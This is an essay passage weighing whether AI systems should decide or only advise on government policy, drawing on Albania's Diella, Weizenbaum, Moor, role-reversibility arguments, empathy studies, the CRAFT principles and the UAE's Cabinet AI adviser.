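The system would also be hard to test because governments make few major decisions. Suppose, generously, that people could always tell afterwards which of two options had been better, that ministers pick the better one half the time, and that the system picks it 60% of the time. It would take about 200 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the system's advantage from luck, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. A government makes hundreds of small decisions but very few on the scale of a new pension system or a war, and skill at small decisions may not carry over to large ones.

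Sætra suggests that AI could experiment continuously and update its policies as people's preferences and behaviour change. This would be much more useful for decisions that a government repeats and can easily reverse than for those it can't undo. A system might adjust the timing of traffic lights, or change a fuel payment month by month, and learn fairly quickly whether the change was working.

Some defenders reply that the system only has to do better than human decision-makers, and that if people can't tell whether it chose the best option, they can't show that it did any meaningful damage either. The second claim doesn't follow, because a failed policy can do obvious harm even when it's unclear whether the alternatives would have done more. The reply also undermines the case for delegation, because if nobody can assess the system's choices, nobody has shown that it does better than people.

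Another argument for letting a model decide is that human intuition has a poor record. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only through long practice in surroundings regular enough to predict. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts do not. Algorithms tend to do better than people where the clues are weak, because they use the clues consistently. The improvement may be small, such as being right 55 times in 100 instead of 50, and a computer has nothing to learn from where there are no useful clues.

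The second premise is therefore most believable for narrow decisions that have an agreed aim, are made many times and show results quickly, and least believable for the large, contested decisions people usually have in mind when they imagine a computer running a country.

### From a better method to a duty to defer

The third premise is that the choice of method is a moral matter. People in public office owe the public the best decisions they can make with the time and resources they have. Trying hard doesn't excuse using a poor method, so if another method is proven better, they must adopt it unless they have an exceptional reason not to. The philosopher Jason Brennan's "competence principle" supports this. He holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith.

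The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began comparing clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, similarly argued that it was unethical to forecast something important about a patient or a prisoner by a less accurate and more expensive method merely because it felt warmer.

This argument is persuasive within limits. A health minister who ignored a reliable early-warning system and trusted her instincts about an epidemic would deserve blame if people died as a result. But the duty to use the better method applies only when that method is available and has been shown to be better, and a method that was accurate but treated some group unfairly would not count as better.

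A duty to use a system is also weaker than a duty to obey it. The health minister could meet the first duty by reading the warning, asking what it was based on and giving reasons if she took a different course. The premise therefore supports only a system that recommends, in the terms of the earlier table. To justify a system that decides, a defender has to show that ministers make the results worse when they change the system's recommendations.

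One argument for letting a model decide is that a minister who often overrules a reliable system without good reason does harm. Suppose the system makes 100 choices between two options and picks the better one 80 times. A minister reverses ten of its choices but has no special ability to spot its mistakes. On average, eight of those ten were right and two were wrong, so she spoils eight good decisions and rescues two. The number of good decisions falls from 80 to 74.

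The total changes if she can tell which choices are bad. If she reverses ten decisions and seven of them were mistakes, it rises to 84. Ministers sometimes know things that aren't in the data, such as a private warning from a foreign government or a strike that a union is about to call. A minister and a system working together might therefore be the best available method, so any proof that the system is superior has to compare it with that combination as well as with the minister alone. The example also assumes that each choice has a right answer, which brings back the problem of disputed aims.

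The premise also leaves open who has the right to decide. The philosopher John Danaher objects that opaque algorithms would make government illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights.

### Albania's Diella

A machine has no family to favour and no use for a bribe. If that makes its decisions incorruptible, letting it decide would address self-interest in government, which advice alone can't fix. *Synthetic political actors*, a 2026 study of AI candidates and parties, connects such projects with claims that algorithms make politics more efficient and neutral. Albania's government has made the boldest such claim, about a system called Diella.

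Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as a minister for public procurement. He promised that public tenders, in which firms bid for state contracts, would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

In parliament, screens showed the system's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, giving a speech. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, relaying a report from the Spanish newspaper *El País*, summarises the speech's argument that Diella had no relatives to favour, no friends to reward with contracts and no emotions to cloud its judgement. Rama often describes Albania as a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody.

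The presidential decree that approved the cabinet on 15 September did not list Diella, and it made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in making decisions. The government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or how people supervised it, and an Albanian IT specialist told DW that it was just a chatbot.

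The government can point to Diella's help with paperwork. By November 2026 it was crediting Diella with more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The government's own figures may reflect a useful service, but they include no record of it evaluating bids, and the government was still presenting procurement as a new task for the system.

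Meanwhile, prosecutors had begun investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology company owners. At that point no one had been indicted and the investigation was continuing, so these remain allegations. The tenders that prosecutors consider suspect do not include the contract to develop Diella.

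A machine that can't take a bribe removes one opportunity for corruption but leaves others, including any that come with control of the machine. Prosecutors suspect, for example, that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If this happened, software that scored every bid fairly would not have prevented it, because the crime took place outside the scoring. People can also corrupt a tender by writing its requirements to suit one firm, or by keeping rivals from bidding.

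Procurement plans have moved slowly. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice probably from 2026, reports that the economy minister set a target of autumn the following year for bringing AI into the process, about two years after Rama's promise. Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026, the date of Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to gather their papers. Work on setting up the system was only beginning.

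On this description, AI would inform the people who award contracts. But six days earlier, Rama had said he was aiming for a procurement process run entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026). Yet Digi24 also quotes him as saying that the government is not handing Diella responsibility for final decisions. These statements imply quite different levels of authority for the system, and the government has not yet fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders.

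At the November presentation, Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which is due to join Diella soon and handle a range of procurement processes. He hoped that letting losing bidders check every page would convince Albanians that the winners deserved to win. Albeu quotes him as saying that the process would be "manually auditable" and would not be "closed off on Diella's screen".

This sensible safeguard changes the reason for trusting the result. The speech in parliament had based that trust on the machine having no relatives or friends. With manual checks, a losing bidder can trust the result because she can read the file and complain, which would be just as good a reason if an official had picked the winner.

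Diella's record so far reveals little about whether AI could make better policy than ministers do, so it neither supports nor refutes the second premise. No public evidence shows that Diella has awarded a contract, and awarding one would mean applying rules to a single case rather than making policy. The case shows more about who gains power when a government calls a machine a minister. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) notes that the prime minister's office and executive agencies such as AKSHI supervise the system, and that no parliamentary body is responsible for it. Wiener saw this danger in Dubarle's machine.

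Verfassungsblog recommends pilot programmes with clear measures of performance and fairness, public reports, parliamentary oversight and independent audits. In a pilot, Diella and human officials could also score the same bids separately, and auditors could compare the results. This would give Albania some evidence about whether Diella awards contracts more fairly than people do.

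## The case that a system without feeling must not decide

Many people think that a system without feelings should not decide what happens to people, no matter how good its forecasts are. But when Diella "spoke" to Albania's parliament, its lack of emotions was one of its selling points, because feelings could not cloud its judgement.

### What "it has no feeling" can mean

Someone who makes this objection may mean any of four things:

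- **It feels nothing.** The system has no experiences, so cutting a widow's pension causes it no discomfort.
- **It does not care what happens to people.** Their welfare matters to the calculation only if the instructions include it.
- **It cannot understand what a loss is like.** It may have processed ten thousand descriptions of a cold bedroom, but it has never been cold.
- **It can suffer no consequence of its own decision.** It will never pay the tax, wait for the operation or lose its seat.

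People and institutions can have some of these without the others: feeling, caring, understanding and facing consequences. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel nothing for her last patient and still check the dose twice because she cares what happens to him. A minister can care a great deal about bereaved parents without understanding what they have lost. A company has no feelings, but a court can fine it or close it down. A minister who retires next week will escape most of the consequences of what he signs today, even though he is capable of feeling.

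The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that current models have no emotions and do not care whether a user is suffering. Some philosophers consider the question of feeling less settled, especially for future systems. The case for letting AI decide policy doesn't depend on the answer, because its defenders claim only that the system would get better results. Their opponents have to show that good results are not enough, or that a system without feeling could not reliably produce them.

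### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, an early chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966. He was alarmed to find that people who used it believed the computer was intelligent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) also quotes him on a more personal motive. He came from Germany, and he said that because he knew how German academics had behaved under Hitler, he could not sit by and watch his own institution.

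His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. A short summary of the same title from the Social Science Research Council explains that deciding is computation, so a programmer can eventually write it down. Choosing takes judgement, which can include emotions and other factors that can't be expressed as numbers. A person can choose between an apple and an orange without first scoring them.

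Calculating the weighted sum in the fuel-bill example is deciding in this sense. Before that can happen, somebody has to convert a cold home and a pound of public money into points on a scale. Under Weizenbaum's distinction, the choice comes at that earlier stage, when a minister judges how much each should count.

He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would reach them on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

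Two arguments support this complaint. The first is that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. The word "now" limits this claim to the machines of 1976, so a better machine could overturn it. The second argument applies however advanced the computer is. People learn what matters by growing up in a human body among other people, and a computer must learn some other way, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. This argument is mainly about understanding, and it would hold even for a computer that had feelings of its own kind.

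Weizenbaum's examples were mostly judges and psychiatrists, but he was also concerned about government. In a 1985 interview that Berry quotes, he feared that people would increasingly turn "social and political problems" over to computers. Like Wiener, he thought the habit of mind predated computers. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes his view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic picture of human beings.

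### McCarthy's review and the answer to it

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford University's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. He attributed its positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. He also thought that Weizenbaum's attack on the mechanistic view of life, if taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology.

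Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, called the remark about appointments "simply indecent" and denied holding several views the review attributed to him. For example, he had written that he saw no way to set a limit on how powerfully computers might reason. He also denied that science was wrong, arguing that science, religion or any other system of thought gives an impoverished view of the world when people treat it as the only legitimate one.

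Their real disagreement was about psychotherapy, which both men thought was sometimes worth doing. McCarthy saw no good objection to a machine doing it if it cured the patients. Defenders of AI government use the same test of results. Weizenbaum replied that a lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to regard themselves as objects, and he did not see how a treatment with that effect could count as a cure.

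The part of Weizenbaum's answer about surgeons fits government better than the part about therapy. He accepted that a surgeon has to keep some distance from the patient in order to cut, and that everyone needs a clinical attitude at times. But he thought the surgeon should still see the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being". He believed that many surgeons lose this perception and eventually see everybody, including themselves, as things to cut and sew.

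A finance minister who divides up a hospital budget also has to think in totals. By Weizenbaum's standard she does nothing wrong as long as she remembers what the totals consist of. But two ministers could sign the same budget, one remembering and the other not, and the patients would get the same care. Weizenbaum can reply that the minister who forgets will eventually cut something the other would have protected. That is plausible, but it turns his moral objection into a prediction about results, which was McCarthy's test.

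Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, made a similar move more openly. Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, thanked McCarthy for the review but wanted to separate the book's good points from its shrill tone. He expected an enormous cultural gap between people and any intelligent computer. He thought social scientists could say how much culture a judge or a psychiatrist needs to share with a client, and that a computer would share too little. He considered a computer unsuitable for these roles "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". This objection weakens as the gap narrows, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has taken in far more of the culture than any machine of 1976.

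In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat people's illnesses better than any member of their society can. Similarly, a computer never gets an infection but may still recommend the right antibiotic. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of them acceptable.

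Moor wanted people to judge a computer's competence by evidence. If a decision is clearly right or wrong, as in betting on a horse, they can check the computer's record. If the standards are fuzzy, they can examine the reasons it gives. He could imagine a computer defending its judgments with detailed legal precedents or even a superb theory of justice, though he thought this might never happen.

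Moor's antibiotic example favours computers because the doctor and the patient want the same thing. His one permanent exception was that a computer should never settle people's most basic goals and values, or how these rank against each other. He thought this would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. But ranking those goals is a large part of national policy. Governments hardly ever give up health or prosperity as a goal, yet every budget changes the priority between them. So although Moor rejected Weizenbaum's argument, his own rule would stop a computer from setting those priorities.

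### Those who judge should be liable to judgement

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, looked for a defence of human judgement that would survive the arrival of machines better than any expert. People often say that humans should stay involved because they catch the machine's mistakes. The two legal scholars expected that argument to wear thin as the technology improved. Theirs runs roughly as follows:

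1. In a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be exposed to decisions of the same kind. They and the people they decide about should be able, in some meaningful sense, to change places.
2. An AI system can't change places with a defendant, because nobody can try it or send it to prison.
3. So an AI system should not judge defendants, even if its verdicts are more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror could be on trial herself next year, and knowing this gives her verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality. They add, half jokingly, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

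This argument depends on the system's inability to suffer consequences. A machine with a rich emotional life would still fail the test if no court could try it. Feeling matters indirectly, because a juror's own exposure to trial affects her attitude. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that changing places makes mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Mercy usually means sparing someone whom the rules allow us to punish. A program that shortened the sentence of every prisoner with a terminal illness would be applying a lenient rule instead.

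Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that changing places is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. If the point is to stop judges favouring their own class, for instance, human judges may need to be subject to the law, but a system with no class might not. This reply works only if the ideal is a means to something else. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson regard it as part of democratic equality itself, so for them a fair verdict from a judge who is not subject to the law would still fall short of that equality.

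A review of the 2019 article on Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship they admire, extends the idea to the directors and commissioners of public agencies. The idea also extends naturally to ministers. In one respect it fits them better than judges, because a minister lives under her own laws every day. She pays the taxes she sets, and she becomes an ordinary citizen again when she leaves office.

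The argument also fits human ministers poorly because they may never face the hardships their decisions impose. A minister who sets the winter fuel payment has probably never had to choose between heating and food, and probably never will. A sixty-year-old who votes for conscription will not be called up. These ministers could change places with the people affected only in theory. The prospect of losing an election probably makes them more careful than the remote chance of poverty does, and it affects a minister whether or not she can imagine being cold.

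Governments also use formulas to set large sums, though a formula can't change places with anyone. When a law ties pensions to prices, for example, a formula sets next year's pension. Few people object, because the legislators who adopted the formula will grow old themselves. The argument therefore allows a system to apply a formula that parliament has chosen. It counts against letting a system choose the formula, although less strongly than it counts against a robot juror.

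### Recognition by someone who can bear the weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a different argument, about what a decision expresses to the person who has to live with it. It has four steps:

1. People are entitled to recognition respect, which is the respect due to them simply as human moral agents. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.
2. Some decisions reach the core of a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Here respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight", meaning that they adopt the judgement as their own, for this person, aware of what it will do to her life.
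3. An AI system may reach the same conclusion, but it can't take it on in this way. It has no self-consciousness, and it does not share human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such decisions to AI fails to respect the person, even when the decision is right.

The last clause distinguishes Susienka's objection from a worry about whom to blame for mistakes. She thinks something has gone wrong even if every human expert would have agreed with the machine, so no improvement in accuracy could answer her objection. She also denies that agentic AI changes this, because a system that does more by itself is no closer to recognising anyone.

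This argument is persuasive for a judge or a doctor, who has a duty to the particular person in front of her. It is harder to apply to a minister. Susienka objects partly that AI relies on statistics, when she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". But national policy always treats people as members of categories. "Every household with less than £20,000" is a category whether a minister or a model sets the threshold, and the minister will never meet most of the families just above it. If it is disrespectful to treat people as members of a category, human governments are also disrespectful in every budget.

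Human lawmakers also often fail to give reasons. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes the law professor Aziz Huq as observing that legislatures routinely change people's lives without adequate justification. An AI government that didn't explain its decisions would therefore often leave citizens no worse off in this respect.

A weaker kind of recognition exists at the national level. A minister can hear from the families who would lose out from a cut, then tell parliament that she knows what it will mean for them and that the decision is hers. After a flood, residents often want the minister to come in person, even though her visit won't clear the water from their homes. They seem to want someone with power to see what happened to them, and an AI on a screen would be a strange substitute.

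The second half of Susienka's argument concerns the people who hand decisions over, and it applies directly to national policy. It draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values by which people live together. Citizens who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka expects the same to happen if AI works out people's preferences from their data and acts for them. They would have less and less reason to see the state of the country as their own doing, and would get worse at judging it.

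The objection that AI government would take away the public's responsibility is serious, but it doesn't depend on whether the ruler has feelings. A hereditary king who cared deeply about every decree would take away just as much. The objection is also partly a prediction, and the size of the loss depends on how much responsibility people have now. Sætra's point that most people take little part in politics would make the loss smaller, though someone who agrees with Dewey will want to increase participation rather than give up on it.

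In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds that none of them supports one: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, machines' failure to give reasoned, individual treatment, and wider harm to society. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He is writing about how the state treats individuals, in matters such as welfare and bail, and even there he would keep machines away from decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". A government that followed this advice could automate much of its administration, but people would still have to settle almost every dispute about who should bear the burdens of a policy.

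### Can people be protected without feeling?

The most direct reply to all these arguments is that rules already protect people from decision-makers who feel nothing for them. A judge who despises a defendant must still acquit him if the evidence is weak. Moor took this view when he suggested that nonhuman decision-makers might one day make some of the most humane decisions.

Compassionate people can also do worse than a program. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. As Huq recounts, the city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human judgment, and it then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed that having people in charge does not guarantee humane treatment.

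But a rule protects people only against harms that its writers foresaw. Suppose the fuel payment goes to the person named on the energy bill, and a landlord keeps it while his lodger goes cold. The scheme has met its target and the records show nothing wrong. The lodger writes to his member of parliament, someone in her office finds the letter upsetting, and she raises it with the minister. Here, concern helped people notice a harm that the objective left out. A system that read every complaint might notice the harm sooner, without getting upset. But it would still need a reason to treat the lodger's letter as evidence of a fault in the policy when, by its own measure, the policy was succeeding.

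Another reply is that feeling is a bad guide at the scale of a country. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy, in the sense of feeling what another person feels, works like a spotlight. It picks out people who are near, attractive or similar to us, and it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected, so nobody feels a hundred thousand times worse about a hundred thousand cold homes than about one.

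The standard evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to identifiable victims. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no such difference, which makes the original result less secure.

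Even if the donation effect is small, ministers can be swayed in the same way. One family's story on the evening news can move money that would have done more good elsewhere, and viewers never see the families who lose it. But Bloom still recommends compassion, guided by reasoning about what would help. By compassion he means wanting people to do well without sharing their pain. His argument therefore gives a government reason not to require feeling in whoever makes policy, but no reason to accept a decision-maker that doesn't care.

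### When people find AI more compassionate

Some experiments appear to show that models already do well on compassion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, each with replies from ChatGPT and from people, and judged the replies.

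The preprint *The Kindness Machine* compared AI replies with replies from skilled human writers in its first experiment and from crisis responders, whose job is to talk to people in distress, in another. Participants preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate, even in the second experiment, where they knew which replies came from AI.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they think a person wrote it. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. Those who thought a person had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference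 came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care.

The two results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared AI writing with human writing, and the AI writing was rated higher even when it was labeled as AI. Rubin and colleagues kept the writing the same and changed only the supposed author, which showed that the AI label lowers ratings. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, finds both effects across the research, along with a continuing preference for human empathy. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose between a human reply and one from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies as more empathic and better at making them feel heard.

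These studies do not resemble a citizen's dealings with a government. Participants in the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues judged replies to other people's experiences. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) acknowledge related limits in their research on emotional support. They recruited employed Americans online, the troubles were minor, and they measured the effects immediately. Someone who has just lost her disability payment might react differently to a kind message from the system that stopped it.

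The studies do count against one version of Weizenbaum's argument, that a computer's intelligence is alien to human concerns in every way that matters. If that were true, people should be able to tell from what a computer wrote about grief or joy, but evidently they either can't or don't mind. A model can therefore describe a loss in terms that people recognise, which is useful to anyone drafting a policy on bereavement.

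But a rating of compassion is a reader's opinion of some words. A friend who is also grieving, a practised counsellor, or a program that has learned which sentences people find comforting could all write the same sentence, and the rating doesn't show which of them wrote it. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' study gave the same writing lower ratings when it was labelled as AI-written, so they were partly rating their beliefs about the author. Neither high ratings nor these lower ones show whether the system feels concern. ELIZA's users in 1966 also credited a program with understanding, on much weaker evidence.

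Ovsyannikova's practical explanation for the results in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* is that "AI doesn't get tired". It can keep producing good replies without the emotional strain that wears people down. This is an advantage on a helpline at four in the morning, but it also removes one of the ways we usually recognise concern. A friend who stays up all night with us gives up sleep, which we take as a sign that we matter to him, whereas a model gives up nothing by answering.

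Concern for people also shows in what someone does for them, especially when it requires sacrifice or nobody has asked. The AI had no decisions to make in these experiments. A system could cut a family's fuel payment and then write them a moving letter about how hard the winter must be, and readers might well rate it above a letter from a tired official. A government could use such letters to make harsh policies easier to accept.

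In a more relevant experiment, researchers would give a system a fuel scheme that scores better if it overlooks a small group, such as lodgers, and see whether the system mentions that group unprompted. They would need to repeat this with many schemes and groups. A good record would be evidence that the system reliably protects people, which is what McCarthy and Moor would ask for. It would not satisfy Susienka, because a lodger would still have no one who could acknowledge what the decision meant for him.

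## The case for models that advise and people who decide

A minister who reads the lodger's letter can acknowledge what the fuel scheme did to him, but she may not know how many other lodgers are in the same position. A model could search every complaint and give her an estimate by the afternoon. Under the third view, models read the evidence, compare options and trace effects from one department to another, while people set the aims, choose the policy and answer for the result.

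Someone can believe that a model forecasts better than any official and still want a minister to decide, because a good forecast doesn't settle what the country should want. But this division of roles makes sense only if models and ministers both contribute something significant. Otherwise, ministers could ignore the models or leave the decisions to them.

### What a model can add

Laura Gilbert used to direct the Incubator for AI at 10 Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), she recalls seeing four men from the same school settle a policy there overnight, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. She says this happened more than once. She thinks that in almost every failure, nobody had asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws, and in particular nobody had asked the people who had to deliver the policy.

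Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. It split the probation service in two and put 21 private companies in charge of low- and medium-risk offenders, on contracts that paid by results. But figures on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry couldn't adequately measure what it was paying for. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

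Running the plan through a model could easily have raised the questions of when the data would arrive and whose work it would measure. However, Gilbert reports that probation staff objected and the ministry still went ahead quickly, without a pilot. More advice doesn't help a minister who has stopped listening. But a model might make it less risky to raise a doubt. Gilbert describes misunderstandings that survive because nobody in the room has the "standing or incentive" to correct them. A junior official who contradicts a minister risks her career, but she can run the draft through a model and circulate the list of problems.

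Gilbert's other example shows more clearly where the model's work would stop. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff across England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents", because government sources thought softer language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert has found no polling on whether the public cared, but there were 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders. This research suggests that negative labels make other people expect a person to reoffend, though it doesn't clearly prove that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. A model could find and summarise the research quickly, but a minister would still have to judge whether a possible small effect on reoffending mattered more than how the policy looked to voters.

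Models can also help develop options. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers asked a language model for a strategy to reduce violent crime. They then had it play "virtual stakeholders", invented people with particular concerns, who criticised the draft and suggested changes. The model kept the changes that improved the overall result and repeated the process. The final draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a single request. The researchers thought such drafts were better than a blank page, but fit only to start a discussion among people.

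Models may help most by tracing effects across departments, because no single official sees the whole government. For example, a change to school meals might affect children's health, and the health ministry would get the savings while the education ministry paid the bill. The Political Quarterly cites research on Colombia in which optimising the allocation of only 10% of public funds could improve the government's performance against its policy targets by up to 50%. That figure is a best case, and it measures progress towards targets the government already had, so it isn't evidence that a model could have chosen them.

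### What people keep

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota wrote *This Is No Way to Rule a Country* in response to Albania's Diella. They accept that algorithms can optimise efficiency but hold that algorithms "can't decide between competing values". They consider such choices the heart of democratic politics.

This is too strong if taken literally, because a weighted sum does choose between such values once somebody has supplied the weights. But it can't show that the weights are right. An election can at least settle what the country will do, in a way that the loser has some reason to accept. Schmidt and Sorota's argument is therefore more persuasive as a claim about who has the right to choose than about what software can do.

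They also object that algorithms might set budgets or benefits without explanation or appeal. A government could fix part of this by providing explanations and a way to appeal. They add that there would be no one to hold accountable, which is harder to fix because someone must have the power to change the decision as well as explain it.

Schmidt and Sorota would instead use AI to help the public take part. When Uber's arrival in Taiwan in 2013 set off disputes between taxi drivers and riders, the Taiwanese platform vTaiwan used AI tools to support discussion among large numbers of people. Schmidt and Sorota suggest that models could give voters as well as ministers better advice by summarising thousands of comments, explaining trade-offs in plain language and helping people work out what they want.

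RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) also recommends that AI support human judgement while policymakers and the public keep the final decision. Keeping that decision in practice requires more than a minister's signature. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), by Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, sets out five working rules. It compares a model to a calculator, but one that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact answer. The examples in the last column apply the rules to the fuel payment.

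| Principle | Practice it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, keep the ability to work without it, and choose the model, data and infrastructure instead of accepting the provider's defaults | Officials can still cost each scheme if the supplier withdraws the model |
| Rigour | Check the model's output against original sources and with human experts | An analyst opens the housing survey behind the estimate of cold homes |
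| Accountability | Name a specific person who answers for each decision the model contributes to | The energy minister explains to parliament why the scheme missed lodgers |
| Fairness | At each stage, find out whom or what the model under-represents, and use sources from beyond it | Officials ask tenants' groups about families who pay for heating through their rent |
| Transparency | State where and how officials used the model, with more detail as its role moves from wording to substance | The government discloses that a model compared the schemes |

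The principles depend on one another. Fourie and colleagues think accountability is possible only once control and rigour are in place. For example, a minister who can't check the figures can't explain a bad decision, even if she apologises for it.

The rules also have drawbacks. Control means paying people to keep skills the model could replace, and rigour uses some of the time the model saves. Fourie and colleagues derive the rules from known risks, such as invented sources, leaks of sensitive information and the loss of officials' skills. They don't report testing whether ministries that follow the rules make better policy. They applied the transparency rule to their own paper, disclosing that a model helped collect sources, criticised parts of the text and wrote the first draft of their summary table.

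### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its Cabinet from 2026, as The National reported in *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025).

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced a much larger plan on 23 April 2026. Within two years, 50% of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it, which encourages them to automate services and gives them less reason to admit when doing so was a mistake.

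On 2 September the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet. They compare each subject with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations based on approved sources. The system also links new subjects to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

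Defenders of AI advice hope that models can trace a policy's effects across many areas. An Emirati AI expert quoted by the state news agency, WAM (2026), gave the example of a transport policy that also affects the economy, infrastructure and society. The government has not released its AI advisers' assessments, so outsiders can't judge how well they trace such effects.

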